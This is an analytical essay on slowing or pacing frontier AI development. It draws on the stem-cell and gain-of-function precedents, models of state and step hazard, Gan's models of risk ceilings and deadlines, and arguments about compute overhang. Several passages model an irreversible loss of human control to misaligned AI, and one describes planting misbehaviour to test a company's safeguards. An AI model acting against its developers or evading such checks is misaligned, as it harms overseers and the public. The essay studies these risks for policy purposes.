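Compared with research in the rest of the world, American output was 51 per cent lower than expected in 2001 and 59 per cent lower in 2002 and 2003. The shortfall averaged 29 per cent between 2004 and 2007, and by 2007 it was no longer statistically detectable.

Researchers at the 25 top-ranked American universities returned almost to the expected level, while those at other institutions recovered only in part. Papers that Americans wrote with foreign colleagues dipped in 2001 and then showed no further effect. In interviews, scientists told the team that the policy hurt most where laboratories depended on federal money. Harvard opened a stem-cell institute in 2004 and had about $50 million in donor support by 2006, but it had to keep this work physically separate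 from federally funded research. State money had little to do with the start of the recovery, since no state handed out research grants until New Jersey did in December 2005.

Furman and colleagues call the recovery a rebound, but the federal limits were in force until 2009, so in the terms used here it was mostly displacement, from federal to private funding and towards foreign partners. The return to the expected level in 2007 also didn't make up for the papers that Americans hadn't written in 2002. The method can't track researchers who left for unrelated subjects, because they would no longer cite the founding papers.

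In *Progress in Human Embryonic Stem Cell Research in the United States*, Vakili, McGahan and colleagues (2015) found that American scientists had contributed to 34 per cent of the 1,847 papers on human embryonic stem cells published up to 2010, the same share as in RNA interference. They concluded, more sceptically, that the policy had no significant effect on the total amount of American research.

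I think the two findings are easier to reconcile than they look. Both groups found an early dip followed by a recovery. Furman and colleagues found the largest shortfall in the first five years after the 1998 breakthrough, but only 42 of the papers that Vakili and colleagues counted appeared in those years, so they have little effect on a total for the whole period.

Vakili and colleagues found that publications grew in the five states that began funding the research in 2005 and 2006, and fell after about 2007 in the states that never funded it. They also found that American stem-cell scientists worked with colleagues in countries with permissive rules 3.9 times as often as with colleagues in restrictive ones, compared with 1.5 times in other stem-cell and RNA-interference work. The American share did fall in the creation of new cell lines, which the policy specifically targeted. Moon and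 Cho, in an earlier analysis that Vakili and colleagues cite, found that permissive countries put extra effort into creating new lines, especially between 2002 and 2005.

The Scientist's *Stem Cell Research's Reversal of Fortune* claimed something close to a backfire, arguing that the limits had increased stem-cell funding and research worldwide by spurring states, companies and donors to act. Some evidence supports this. Vakili and colleagues put state funding at $250 million in 2007, while NIH, the National Institutes of Health, spent about $88 million on human embryonic stem cells in 2008. But Furman and colleagues note that by 2007 researchers had received only a limited part of the money states had approved, and nobody knows what the federal government would have spent without the limits. Whether the policy backfired also depends on its aim. It succeeded if the aim was to keep federal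 money out of the destruction of further embryos, but it may have backfired if the aim was to have fewer embryos destroyed anywhere, and publication counts can't show whether it did.

### The pause on gain-of-function research

Gain-of-function experiments give an organism new or stronger properties, and the contentious ones make viruses more dangerous to study how a pandemic might start. After a series of accidents at government laboratories, the US government paused new funding from October 2014 to December 2017 for experiments likely to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful or more easily spread through the air among mammals. According to Epstein (2025), in *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens*, the pause covered every federal agency, so a laboratory refused by one agency could not take the project to another. It did not cover privately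 funded research, and agency heads could exempt work that was urgently necessary for public health or national security.

The evidence here consists of counts and recollections, with no control group. Francis Collins, then the director of NIH, said that the pause had affected 21 projects already under way and that 10 of them later received exemptions, according to Newser's *The Moratorium Was 'Unprecedented.' Now It's Over*. That leaves 11 projects without exemptions. Epstein reports that two frozen projects went to the new review committee in 2018, which approved both with changes to reduce the danger. The other nine may have dropped the contested experiments, found other money or ended, and each outcome would mean something very different for an evaluation.

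During the pause on gain-of-function research, one prominent laboratory displaced its work to a safer method. Yoshihiro Kawaoka, whose work on bird flu had helped start the controversy, told CIDRAP (*Feds lift gain-of-function research pause, offer guidance*) that his team had been using a system without live virus to identify mutations that help bird flu viruses copy themselves in mammalian cells. Once the pause ended, he planned to propose testing those mutations in the virus itself. The team had therefore built up a list of experiments for later, which could have produced a rebound, although the proposals still had to pass review.

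The pause also held back research beyond its target. Undark's *The Long, Contentious Battle to Regulate Gain-of-Function Work* (2024) describes how Andrew Pekosz, a virologist at Johns Hopkins, had to put all his laboratory's work on seasonal flu on hold, although he was not proposing to create a new virus. Christopher Brooke at the University of Illinois lost a few months on a grant for a strain he considers low-risk. Seema Lakdawala, who had been through a month-long search of NIH freezers, cut back her work with dangerous pathogens when she opened her own laboratory in 2015. Criminologists would call this spread of restraint diffusion. It is welcome when it reduces crime, but much of the research affected here was harmless and possibly useful.

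It is unclear whether the pause moved any dangerous work abroad. Undark quotes an anonymous scientist who pointed out that "these rules aren't everywhere" and wondered who would do the research instead. That is a reasonable worry, but it isn't evidence that anything moved. The best-known foreign case is an NIH-funded project at the Wuhan Institute of Virology, which built hybrid coronaviruses while the pause was in force. NIH had decided that the pause didn't cover the project, on condition that work stop if a hybrid grew more than ten times as well as the original virus. Critics thought the pause should have covered it. The case would show displacement only if the work went to Wuhan because of the pause.

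Nobody has a reliable figure for how much work there was to displace. The review system that replaced the pause considered only four projects in seven years. But in a survey of biosafety professionals, 63 of the 361 who answered said their institutions did research that might create such enhanced viruses. Epstein concludes that either these respondents misunderstood the definition or the policy was missing most of the work.

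Planned lengths were also a poor guide to how long the pauses lasted. In January 2012 a group of flu researchers voluntarily agreed to stop similar work for 60 days, but the pause lasted a year. The 2014 pause had no end date and lasted more than three years. In July 2026 the government went further and prohibited federal funding for "dangerous" gain-of-function research. CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* reports that officials plan only to explore ways to cover privately funded work, so private funding is again an obvious place for displaced research to go.

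### The first arrival sets the date

The total harm from carbon emissions or burglary is the sum of the harm in each place. A tonne of carbon dioxide does the same damage wherever a factory emits it, so a policy with a leakage rate of 14 per cent keeps 86 per cent of its benefit. Some dangers from AI work roughly this way. For instance, the amount of fraud that criminals commit with AI models depends on how many of them have access.

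But the danger that most concerns advocates of pacing comes from somebody building AI above a certain level at all. For that danger, the date that matters is the one on which the first developer gets there. If developer i would have reached the level in month tᵢ, and the measure delays it by dᵢ months (a negative number if it speeds up), then

delay to the world = min(tᵢ + dᵢ) − min(tᵢ)

where min picks the earliest date among all developers.

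In a hypothetical case, a leader is due to reach a given level of AI capability in month 18 and a rival in month 24. A measure that covers only the leader delays it by ten months.

| Situation | Leader arrives | Rival arrives | Delay to the world |
|---|---|---|---|
| No measure | Month 18 | Month 24 | None |
| Rival carries on as before | Month 28 | Month 24 | 6 months |
| Rival slows by three months because it has less to copy | Month 28 | Month 27 | 9 months |
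| Rival gains two months by hiring the leader's staff | Month 28 | Month 22 | 4 months |
| Rival gains seven months | Month 28 | Month 17 | Minus 1 month |
| Measure delays both by ten months | Month 28 | Month 34 | 10 months |

If the rival carries on as before, the leader's ten-month delay sets the world back only six months, because the rival was six months behind. The other four months are lost without any displacement, so a leakage rate would be zero. The calculation therefore needs another deduction for how close the nearest uncovered developer already was. A measure that covers only the leader can't delay the world by more than the rival's lag unless the rival slows too. Delaying the leader by two years would gain nothing further, though the drawbacks would keep growing.

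Who receives the displaced work also matters more than how much is displaced. If the leader's departing staff sped up a third developer by ten months, that developer would arrive in month 35 instead of month 45, and the date of the first arrival would not change. A much smaller gain at the rival would bring that date forward.

Uncertainty about when the rival will arrive reduces the expected delay in this example. Suppose the rival is equally likely to arrive in month 18 or month 30, so its average date is still month 24. The measure causes no delay if the rival arrives in month 18 and the full ten months if it arrives in month 30, so the expected delay is five months. A calculation that used only the rival's average date would give six.

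*Let's think about slowing down AI* (Grace, 2022) lists among the common arguments against slowing down the objection that slowing careful developers lets reckless ones win the race. The example shows how this could happen. Even the six-month delay changes who gets there first, and if the rival is less careful, the world could end up in more danger despite having more time. Grace also warns against dismissing a rule as worthless because it won't stop every dangerous project. In the example, a rule that misses the rival entirely still gains six months. How much time a real rule gains depends on how far behind the uncovered developers are.

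### Separating displacement from ordinary growth

Suppose the leader slows and the rival arrives in month 22, two months earlier than forecast. The leader's former staff may have helped the rival, or the forecast may have been wrong. Recording the forecast in advance can't show which explanation is right, because forecasts of AI progress have shifted by more than two months from one quarter to the next.

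Timing can help show whether a measure caused a rival's extra growth. If it did, the growth should not have started long before anyone expected the measure. This is why Furman and colleagues relied on the stem-cell policy coming as a surprise. AI companies will see most rules coming, because governments debate them for months. A rival might start hiring early, and a leader might bring forward a training run, which would make it harder for an evaluator to see a break in the trend.

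Better evidence would trace what moved from the leader to the rival, such as researchers who switched employers or data-centre space that the leader gave up and the rival rented. Knowledge is harder to trace, though one researcher who changes jobs may bring the rival an idea more valuable than a data centre full of chips.

Another useful check is whether growth was greatest where work could most easily move. Vakili and colleagues found growth in states that had offered money and in partnerships with countries whose rules allowed the work. In AI, displacement should help a rival that can rent the leader's old chips and hire its staff more than one that can do neither. If both rivals speed up equally, a general cause such as better hardware is more likely.

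The hardest part of measuring displacement is finding a control group that follows the same general trend as the regulated companies without receiving any of the work they give up. Furman and colleagues rejected other kinds of stem-cell research as their main control because scientists could easily switch into it. Nearly all AI developers are unsuitable for the same reason, since they could hire from the leader or win its customers. Rivals that learn from the leader also lose some of that help when the leader slows, so no change in a rival's speed could mean either that no displacement occurred or that displacement offset the lost help.

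## When extra time lowers risk and when it adds to it

Suppose a measure delays dangerous AI by a year, after accounting for displacement and rebound. The delay lowers overall risk only if what people learn in that year reduces risk by more than an extra year with existing models adds.

### State hazard and step hazard

State hazard is the danger that builds up with each month a model exists. The longer a company runs a capable model, the more chances the model has to act against its developers' intentions and the more chances people have to misuse it. Step hazard is the danger that comes with each advance to a stronger model, whose properties nobody knows yet. The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the distinction in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. Toby Ord, another philosopher, calls step hazard "transition risk" (Binder 2021, *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk*).

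Suppose a company builds three models in turn and uses each for six months. Each month of use adds 1 point of state hazard, and each advance to a new model adds 5 points of step hazard. Over 18 months, the state hazard adds up to 18 points and the step hazard to 15, for a total of 33. If a rule makes the company spend 12 months on each model, the state hazard doubles to 36. The step hazard stays at 15 because the company still makes three advances, so the total rises to 51. The delay lowers total risk only if safety researchers use the extra time to cut these hazards by more than about 35 per cent on average.

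In general,

total hazard = sum over capability levels of (state hazard per month × months spent there) + sum of step hazards

In the formula, slowing down changes only the number of months. It assumes an advance is equally dangerous however quickly a company makes it, which is doubtful if a company in a hurry also tests less.

### Gan's model

To judge a real measure, a regulator would need to know how fast safety research reduces these hazards. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, Gan (2026), an economist at Texas A&M University, works out the consequences of different rates. Gan models one company during takeoff, from the Automated Coder to AI that beats top human experts at nearly everything. The company divides its compute among customers, capability research and safety research, which get 45, 50 and 5 per cent respectively at full speed. Total compute doubles every six months,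 and takeoff lasts 18 months.

Capability research moves the frontier, and it speeds up as the models doing the research improve. Safety research adds to a stock of knowledge, S, which reduces the hazard of every later model:

hazard rate = [state hazard + step hazard per unit of capability × speed of progress] × e^(−S)

Adding 0.69 to S halves the hazard, because 0.69 is the natural logarithm of 2.

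The hazard rate is the chance per month of catastrophe, here an irreversible loss of human control over AI, given that it hasn't happened yet. Hazard rates add up over time to a cumulative hazard, H. Probabilities don't add up in the same way, because a world that has already lost control can't lose it again. The conversion is

probability of catastrophe = 1 − e^(−H)

The AI Futures Project puts the risk at 75 per cent at full speed and expects 40 per cent under regulation. The chance of avoiding the outcome is e^(−H), where H is the cumulative hazard. At full speed that chance is 25 per cent, so H = ln 4, or 1.386. Under regulation it is 60 per cent, so H = 0.511. Cutting the risk from 75 to 40 per cent therefore means removing 63 per cent of the hazard.

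Gan uses that fall to set the productivity of safety research, meaning how much hazard a month of it removes. The calculation treats regulation as a 12-month pause at the start of takeoff, during which compute stays constant and safety research continues at its usual share. For the pause to account for the whole fall, each month of research has to remove 8.3 per cent of all later hazard. Gan calls this the fitted productivity and expresses other values relative to it, so a productivity of 0.5 means that a month of research adds half as much knowledge.

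### Keeping a ceiling and a deadline

Gan then asks whether a regulator could promise both a ceiling on the hazard rate and a limit on delay. The ceiling is 0.0492 a month, or about 1.6 per cent for each of three companies, which is close to the AI Futures Project's proposed cap. The limit is that no level of capability may arrive more than 12 months late, since the group thinks a rival would need about a year to catch up with a leader that had stopped. The model does not include the rival.

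The hardest test is the last model. Without any safety knowledge its state hazard would be 2.82 a month, which would bring catastrophe within a month with 94 per cent probability. The company has to reduce that to the ceiling in time:

- The last model's hazard is 2.82 ÷ 0.0492, or about 57 times the ceiling.
- Halving it about 5.8 times would bring it down to the ceiling, since 2^5.8 is about 57.
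- Each halving takes 2.9 months with all compute in safety research, so the work takes at least 17.2 months before rounding.
- The company has 30 months, made up of 18 at full speed and the 12 the deadline allows.
- It can keep both promises only if safety research is at least 17.2 ÷ 30, or 0.57, times as productive as the fitted value.

Each halving takes so long because safety research has diminishing returns. Moving all compute into it raises its share twentyfold, from 5 to 100 per cent, but in the model the company learns only 2.74 times as fast. If research is less than 0.57 times as productive as assumed, no rule lets the company keep both promises, because changing the schedule can't produce the knowledge sooner. Even 0.57 may not be enough, since the calculation leaves no compute for building the models.

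### Learning first, then catching up

Gan also describes a schedule, called learn-then-replay, under which both promises do hold. For the first 12 months the company puts all its compute into safety research and builds no stronger models. Its compute quadruples in that time, so the half it would have needed for capability research at the start is now an eighth of the total. It then follows the original 18-month path with that eighth, reaching every level of capability exactly a year late, and spends the other seven eighths on safety research.

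This schedule needs a productivity of at least 0.69. The extra requirement comes mostly from step hazard, which is as large as the state hazard at full speed, so the company needs one more halving.

At the fitted productivity, the schedule leaves a 2 per cent chance of catastrophe, compared with 75 per cent at full speed. At a productivity of 0.69, the schedule leaves an 8 per cent chance. Comparing that with 75 per cent understates the benefit, because full speed would also be riskier at the lower productivity. Gan calculates that if research were half as productive as assumed and the hazards were unchanged, full speed would carry a 93.5 per cent risk.

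Customers lose only 13 per cent of the value of AI services over five years, even though the company serves nobody for 30 months, because compute and model quality grow so fast that most of the five-year value comes at the end. Customers lose all of the value over the first two years. If takeoff would have lasted 36 months without the measure, the five-year loss would be 43 per cent.

The schedule also has a practical problem, because a company with no customers has no revenue, yet it has to quadruple its compute in a year. Gan assumes that compute grows at the same rate under any rule and lists this assumption among the model's limitations.

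Customers lose less if the regulator can rule out any productivity below the fitted value. The company then learns for 7.5 months and afterwards gives them 39 per cent of its compute, so customers lose 4.1 per cent of the five-year value. The risk at the fitted productivity is 8 per cent. Better evidence about safety research would therefore cut customers' loss by more than two thirds for the same guarantee.

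### When a month stops being worth it

The same model can show when waiting begins to add danger. For a short pause after which the company carries on as before,

value of a month = (share of later hazard that a month of research removes × hazard still to come) − state hazard of the current model

At the start of takeoff, nearly all the hazard lies ahead and the current model is fairly safe. With research at its usual share, the value of a pause is then 0.086 × 1.386 − 0.002, or 0.117 of cumulative hazard. This value falls to zero by month 15.9. After that, a pause makes catastrophe more likely, because the current model is too dangerous and too little hazard remains for new knowledge to prevent. The turning point comes at month 16.7 if the paused company moves its capability compute into safety research, and at month 14.8 if it only serves customers.

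The AI Futures Project, by contrast, considers extra time least useful while models are weak. The disagreement depends largely on whether early safety work still protects later models. In Gan's baseline all of it does, and a 12-month pause works best at the very start. That remains true if productivity triples as models improve. If half of the knowledge also becomes useless by the end of takeoff, the best start moves to month 9.2. Starting the pause then cuts the chance of catastrophe by 47.9 percentage points, compared with 44.8 for an immediate pause. Choosing the best month therefore gains only 3.1 points, and a regulator who waited too long would lose far more.

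If early knowledge loses half its value, learn-then-replay also fails at the fitted productivity, because it then needs 1.07.

### Which numbers are judgments

Gan presents these numbers as implications of the AI Futures Project's judgments, not as estimates. The group supplied the length of takeoff, the 75 and 40 per cent risks, the number of companies and the year of lead. Gan chose most of the rest for illustration, including the initial division of compute, a last model that does research ten times as fast as the first on the same compute, the equal split between state and step hazard, and the assumption that half of safety learning needs no dedicated compute. The fitted productivity comes from these choices, so it is a guess about risk converted into a monthly rate.

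Other people's guesses about the risk are much lower. Gan cites forecasters at Samotsvety, who in 2022 gave a 25 per cent chance of a takeover by misaligned AI by 2100, and surveys of AI researchers with medians of 5 to 10 per cent. The threshold stays at 0.57 with these lower figures only because Gan lowers the ceiling in proportion to the risk. If full-speed risk were 25 per cent and the ceiling stayed at 0.0492, the same arithmetic would require only about 10.5 months of learning and a productivity of 0.35.

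### Fixing the dates or fixing the risk

Rules that allocate compute or restrict the models used in research fix the dates on which AI reaches each level, and the risk then depends on how productive safety research turns out to be. A ceiling on monthly risk fixes the risk instead and lets the dates vary. The choice is similar to that between a pollution tax, which fixes the cost of emitting a tonne, and a quota, which fixes the number of tonnes.

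Gan compared six rules. The table gives the fall in the chance of catastrophe under each rule, in percentage points, and a minus sign means that the risk rises. Full-speed risk is 75 per cent in both columns. Every rule in the table delays the company by a year except the one that takes safety compute from customers, which causes no delay.

| Rule | Fitted productivity | A quarter of it |
|---|---|---|
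| Minimum compute shares for customers and safety research | 58.6 | 15.3 |
| Pause, with the freed compute going to safety research | 54.8 | 20.8 |
| Extra safety compute taken from customers | 29.1 | 7.4 |
| Pause, with all compute serving customers | 12.3 | 6.4 |
| Ceiling on the monthly hazard | 10.5 | −24.5 |
| Lag on the models used for research | 6.8 | −12.1 |

The ceiling does poorly here because Gan's simulated company goes as fast as the ceiling allows and so spends a long time near the limit. Thirty months at a hazard of 0.0492 a month would give a 77 per cent chance of catastrophe. Learn-then-replay has the same ceiling but far less risk because it stays well below the limit most of the time. Gan suggests that a budget for total hazard would limit the overall probability directly, although it would face the same deadline.

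For the second column, Gan loosened the ceiling to keep the delay at a year. If the regulator had kept the ceiling at 0.0492, the company would have fallen 52 months behind, and the risk would still have risen by 20.1 points because the lower monthly danger would have lasted long enough to raise the total.

Whether a ceiling helps when research is weak also depends on whether the 75 per cent risk at full speed already accounts for that weakness. If safety research is half as productive as assumed and full-speed risk is still 75 per cent, the original ceiling raises the risk by 6.6 percentage points. If weak research makes full speed more dangerous than the 75 per cent estimate, the ceiling lowers the risk from 93.5 to 88.1 per cent. In both cases the ceiling causes more than two years of delay and misses the deadline.

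When safety research produces nothing, a slowdown mostly adds state hazard. The minimum shares raise the chance of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points. The lag raises that chance by 16.8 points because it slows the company most towards the end, when models are most dangerous. An early pause is an exception in Gan's model, since the company resumes with more compute and moves through the dangerous levels faster.

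A regulator could also increase safety research without delaying anything, by taking compute from customers. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) finds that taking 11.5 per cent of customers' services during takeoff could reduce the risk from 75 to 51 per cent if most of the added safety work came early. With the same loss of services, slowing capability research as well lowered the risk by less than one further percentage point. Slowing down becomes more useful when the regulator is willing to take more from customers, because each further unit of compute taken is worth more to them.

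### The case for speed

Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, argue that people worried about humanity's long-term survival should usually want technology to develop faster. Their simplest model contains only state hazard, which depends on the level of technology. Moving twice as fast halves the time spent at each level and so halves the danger there. Speed therefore lowers the total risk if advanced technology eventually makes the world safe. Otherwise, catastrophe is eventually certain at any speed.

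In this model, stopping at a dangerous level of technology is unsafe because the danger continues. Trammell and Aschenbrenner imagine a setback that returns the world to 1924. The danger each year might be lower, but humanity would have to go through the nuclear standoffs again, and if such setbacks kept recurring, one of the standoffs would eventually end in disaster. They also expect richer societies to give up more consumption for safety, so danger could first rise with technology and then fall.

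The argument for speed is weaker under step hazard, where each new technology carries the same risk however many others people are developing. Speed then makes no difference to the total risk, and a permanent stop could avoid some of it. Trammell and Aschenbrenner point out that their simplest result applies only when every technology speeds up together. In one of their examples, protective measures improve as time passes, and speeding up technology turns a survivable future into certain catastrophe.

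This limit matters for pacing because a pacing measure slows frontier AI while work on vaccines or safety continues. The main question is whether protection comes with time or with more capable AI. Slowing down gives human researchers the months they need to understand a model, but it also delays protection if the best safety research has to wait for better AI to do it. In Gan's baseline, the company learns at a steady monthly rate, which favours waiting, though the result still holds with a threefold improvement in productivity if early knowledge lasts.

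In a revised version of their paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) find that the growth rate with the least risk is typically positive and may easily be high. Faster growth increases consumption and lowers risk up to that rate, but beyond it, more consumption comes with more risk. Their general result doesn't show whether AI development is above or below that rate.

### The cost of delay to people alive now

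Waiting also has a downside unrelated to AI going wrong. About 170,000 people die every day, and superintelligence might cure many of the diseases that kill them. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) considers only the interests of people now alive, leaving future generations for other work, and compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise be fatal.

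In Bostrom's simplest model, the choice is between launching superintelligence now and never launching it. Without superintelligence, people have on average 40 years left. With it, medicine might keep everyone's risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If x is the chance that AI kills everyone, launching raises average life expectancy when (1 − x) × 1,400 is more than 40, which is true for any x below about 97 per cent. Bostrom recognises that few people would take such a bet, and his later models give less weight to each additional year of life.

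The more useful question is how long to wait. If the risk starts at p₀ and safety work reduces it at a continuous rate r per year, the best delay in Bostrom's basic timing model is

t = (1/r) × ln[p₀ × (m₀ + r) ÷ (m₀ − m₁)]

where m₀ is the yearly death rate before superintelligence (1/40) and m₁ the rate afterwards (1/1,400). Take a starting risk of 50 per cent. If safety work removes 20 per cent of the remaining risk each year, the formula gives a delay of about seven years, by which time the risk is just under 10 per cent. If it removes 90 per cent a year, 20 months are enough. If it removes only 1 per cent a year, the best choice is to launch at once, because people die while they wait for very little extra safety. Very slow progress therefore leads to the same advice as very fast progress, except that when the risk is extreme and safety work achieves almost nothing, the model favours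 never launching.

Bostrom expects extra time to be most useful once developers have a system capable of being superintelligent but haven't fully deployed it. Researchers could then study the real system and use its abilities for safety work, making rapid progress that would soon slow. He therefore favours moving quickly to that point and then pausing, often for months or a few years. He adds that his analysis doesn't by itself support any particular policy, and that a badly run pause could do more harm than good.

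Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, accepts the basic trade-off and thinks it supports waiting for at least a few years. About 60 million of the world's 8 billion people die each year, or 0.75 per cent. He puts the yearly risk of an existential catastrophe from causes other than AI at about 0.1 per cent. Even if safe superintelligence would remove both dangers, waiting is worthwhile for someone who cares mainly about humanity's survival if it lowers the risk from misaligned AI by at least about 0.1 percentage points a year. For someone who cares mainly about people now alive, the threshold is about 1 percentage point a year.

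Bostrom's model has a higher break-even point, about 1.2 percentage points a year when the risk is 50 per cent. One reason is that he converts 40 years of remaining life into a constant death rate of 2.5 per cent a year, over three times the rate Carlsmith uses. Both break-even points are small compared with the assumed gain in Gan's scenario, where a year's pause cuts the risk from 75 to 40 per cent.

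Carlsmith's figure applies to an idealised slowdown that covers everyone, has no side effects and ends when it should. It also counts only dangers from outside AI. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) made a similar comparison, in which a year's delay lowered AI risk by about 1 per cent and raised natural existential risk by 0.0001 per cent. But once companies are running dangerous models, the danger of waiting includes those models' state hazard. In Gan's scenario, a year at the ceiling of 0.0492 a month would carry a 45 per cent chance of catastrophe. A reduction of 1 point a year would be far too small to justify that, so the break-even figure applies to a pause that begins before the models themselves become dangerous.

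Carlsmith also warns against demanding something like a formal proof of safety before ending a slowdown. If the total risk from AI is already down to 1 per cent, further delay can lower it by at most 1 percentage point. With a background risk of 0.1 per cent a year, ten years of waiting would cancel out that gain.

### Evidence a regulator needs first

Nobody has measured how much hazard a month of safety research removes. Amodei believes that better models have greatly raised the productivity of this research in recent years. Gan treats this as a reason for optimism but doesn't put a number on it. In Gan's scenario, a regulator who can't rule out that productivity is half the fitted value can't promise both the ceiling and the deadline, even if they expect the fitted value. A regulator who can rule out anything below 0.69 can promise both by giving up 13 per cent of five-year services. If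 the lowest productivity the regulator can't rule out is between 0.57 and 0.69, it is unknown whether they can promise both.

These thresholds are close together. With safety research at its usual share, the fitted productivity removes about 23 per cent of later hazard in three months, and a productivity of 0.57 removes about 14 per cent. To tell the two productivities apart, a regulator could have testers plant the same kinds of misbehaviour before and after a fixed period of safety work, and count how often the company's safeguards miss them. Automated testing could supply the thousands of trials needed. But a company that misses half as many planted attempts hasn't necessarily halved the chance of catastrophe, since a real attempt may look quite different.

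The regulator also needs to know whether safety work on one model still helps with later ones. Companies have several generations of models, so before any pacing measure begins, they could apply the safeguards developed for an older model to a newer one and measure how much protection remains. If little remains, a long pause on weak models does little for safety and should come later.

Another test would check whether safety work also makes models more capable. When Gan assumes that a fifth of safety compute does so, the ceiling raises the risk by 23.9 points instead of lowering it by 10.5. The companion paper likewise finds that fixing the compute shares before anyone knows how safety research works does little harm unless the research also advances capability. The regulator also needs an estimate of the state hazard of existing models, because it determines how much risk each month of waiting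 adds. METR's difficulty in ruling out misalignment at Anthropic suggests that this estimate would be rough.

Some of the evidence will arrive only after the measure has started, and Bostrom has modelled how to use it. In his model, testers run another test each time safety work cuts a system's risk by a fifth, and the system fails with a probability equal to its remaining risk. The tests can distinguish a terrible system from one that isn't obviously terrible, but they can't reliably distinguish a 10 per cent risk from a 20 per cent one. They still improve the outcome, because a system that keeps passing can be launched early and one that keeps failing can be delayed longer. A pause with a fixed end date can't be adjusted in this way, and Bostrom notes that even good tests are of little use unless decision-makers are willing to change their plans in response to the results.

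## Whether progress catches up after a slowdown

When a pacing measure ends, developers keep the chips and ideas they gathered while it lasted. Opponents of a pause often argue that this overhang would make AI jump forward afterwards. Astral Codex Ten's *Pause For Thought* explains the argument in an account of a 2023 debate among people who all thought AI was dangerous. A six-month pause might slightly slow the search for better methods, because researchers would have fewer large models to test them on, but chips would keep getting faster and cheaper. Companies would then rush to use six months of hardware improvements all at once. Gradual progress gives researchers time to find faults in simpler systems, but after a jump they might face a model far more powerful than any they had studied.

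The argument holds only if chips and ideas keep accumulating during the slowdown, the limit is lifted completely, developers quickly use what has accumulated, and the fast progress that follows is more dangerous than progress without the limit would have been.

### Whether chips and ideas pile up

Chips accumulate during a slowdown only if someone keeps buying them. AI Impacts' *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* points out that AI is one of the main markets for graphics processors and the only market for TPUs, a type of chip made for AI. A ban on better models would therefore probably slow chip development too. It might also drive away investors, who would doubt that a temporary ban would end.

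This reply is strongest when a rule damages the whole AI business, and most pacing proposals don't do that. Under the AI Futures Project's pause, companies could still sell inference, and customers' payments could fund new chips. Minimum compute shares might even encourage companies to buy more chips. Gan notes that rules limiting a ratio can lead companies to expand their output. If a company may use only 5 per cent of its compute for capability research, it has to buy 20 chips to gain one for that research. That is expensive unless customers will pay for most of the other 19.

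No government has restricted training while leaving sales free, so nobody has seen what happens to chip orders. The closest example is Anthropic's six-week delay. Tech Trenches reports that the company's shares rose about 7 per cent on the morning the news broke, although an index provider was adding the stock that day, which forces some funds to buy. Anthropic had also released new models in September and November, so it had recent products to sell, and it had warned investors in its prospectus that safety measures could cost revenue. This shows only that investors tolerated a short delay at one company, and they might react differently to a year-long rule covering every company.

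Demand for existing models could keep companies buying compute for a long time. Kokotajlo argued in an interview with Rodriguez and Cox (2026) that AI frozen at today's abilities would still transform the world on the scale of the internet over 20 years. However, in OpenAI's spending projections, compute growth slows from about 2028 even without a rule to slow AI development.

Ideas also need compute, because researchers test them in experiments. A full pause leaves no compute for experiments, so ideas would probably accumulate more slowly than chips, though some would still accumulate. The AI Futures Project expects that companies might generate training data in advance and that people would keep making inference more efficient. A rule that delays only large training runs would leave a bigger stock of ideas, because experiments would continue.

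### What happened with other technologies

AI Impacts, a research group, searched for overhangs in other technologies using several hundred graphs, drawn from 135 entries in a database of costs and production and from 21 case studies. It looked for steady growth, then a pause with an outside cause, then rapid growth back towards the old trend.

The closest match was the land speed record. Progress stopped in 1939, when the war turned industry to other work, and the record barely advanced until 1963, when a car first broke it with a jet engine, which had been developed for aircraft in the meantime. The record then rose very quickly for two years, almost reached its old trend and stalled again. Few people spend much money on record-breaking cars, and AI Impacts suggests that somebody would have fitted a jet engine sooner if such cars had mattered more.

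Optical cables fit the pattern even better on a graph, but their pause had a technical cause. The next generation of cable needed three changes to work together, so it arrived late and brought a large improvement. Prohibition in the United States did end completely, after 13 years in which industry had become more efficient. Americans drank less after it than before, which doesn't suggest that alcohol had suddenly become much cheaper, though AI Impacts could not find comparable prices. *Are there examples of overhang for other technologies*, a discussion of these findings, adds the US navy between the world wars as a candidate. But the other great powers' navies showed no such pattern, and the size of a navy depends mostly on the international situation.

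AI Impacts concluded that progress after an AI pause would more likely resume at a similar or slower rate. I think the evidence is thinner than several hundred graphs suggest. Of the cases AI Impacts describes in detail, only land speed records and Prohibition involved an outside interruption that later ended completely, and one of those two showed some catch-up. A reader of AI Impacts also raised an important difference between AI and many other technologies. Progress in those technologies is limited by research into the technology itself, which stops during a ban, whereas AI progress might be limited mainly by compute, which would keep getting cheaper.

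The group's better argument is that governments rarely lift a ban completely. When a ban expires, the coalition that won it still exists, and the industry that opposed it is usually poorer. In 1974 the US National Academy of Sciences temporarily halted experiments that combine DNA from different organisms. Strict guidelines replaced the halt the next year, and the rules are still tighter than they were before 1974. If governments only loosen a limit on AI development, developers will use up the overhang slowly.

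A measure that covers one country may end more abruptly. In the 2023 debate, Nora Belrose argued that progress elsewhere would set a deadline for the pause, and that political pressure would then make it difficult to lift the pause gradually. The AI Futures Project's domestic plan has such a deadline, since the group says the United States could speed up again if Chinese dominance became imminent. Matthew Barnett worried instead that an indefinite pause might grow harder to enforce until it collapsed, releasing all the delayed progress at once.

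### How fast a developer could catch up

Gan's model shows what a year of extra chips is worth. Let K(t) be a company's total compute in month t, growing at a rate G, and let x₀ be the share it gives to capability research at full speed. If the company starts τ months late, then at every stage u of its path

x₀e^(−Gτ) × K(τ + u) = x₀ × K(u)

Gan calls this the replay identity. It is why a company on the learn-then-replay schedule needs a smaller share of its chips for capability research. Suppose a company has 100 units of compute, uses 50 for capability research and doubles its total every six months. If it waits a year, it has 400 units, and one eighth of them is 50. The share stays at one eighth as both schedules continue. Three months after the start, the company would have had about 71 units for research at full speed, and three months after the wait, one eighth of its total is also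 about 71.

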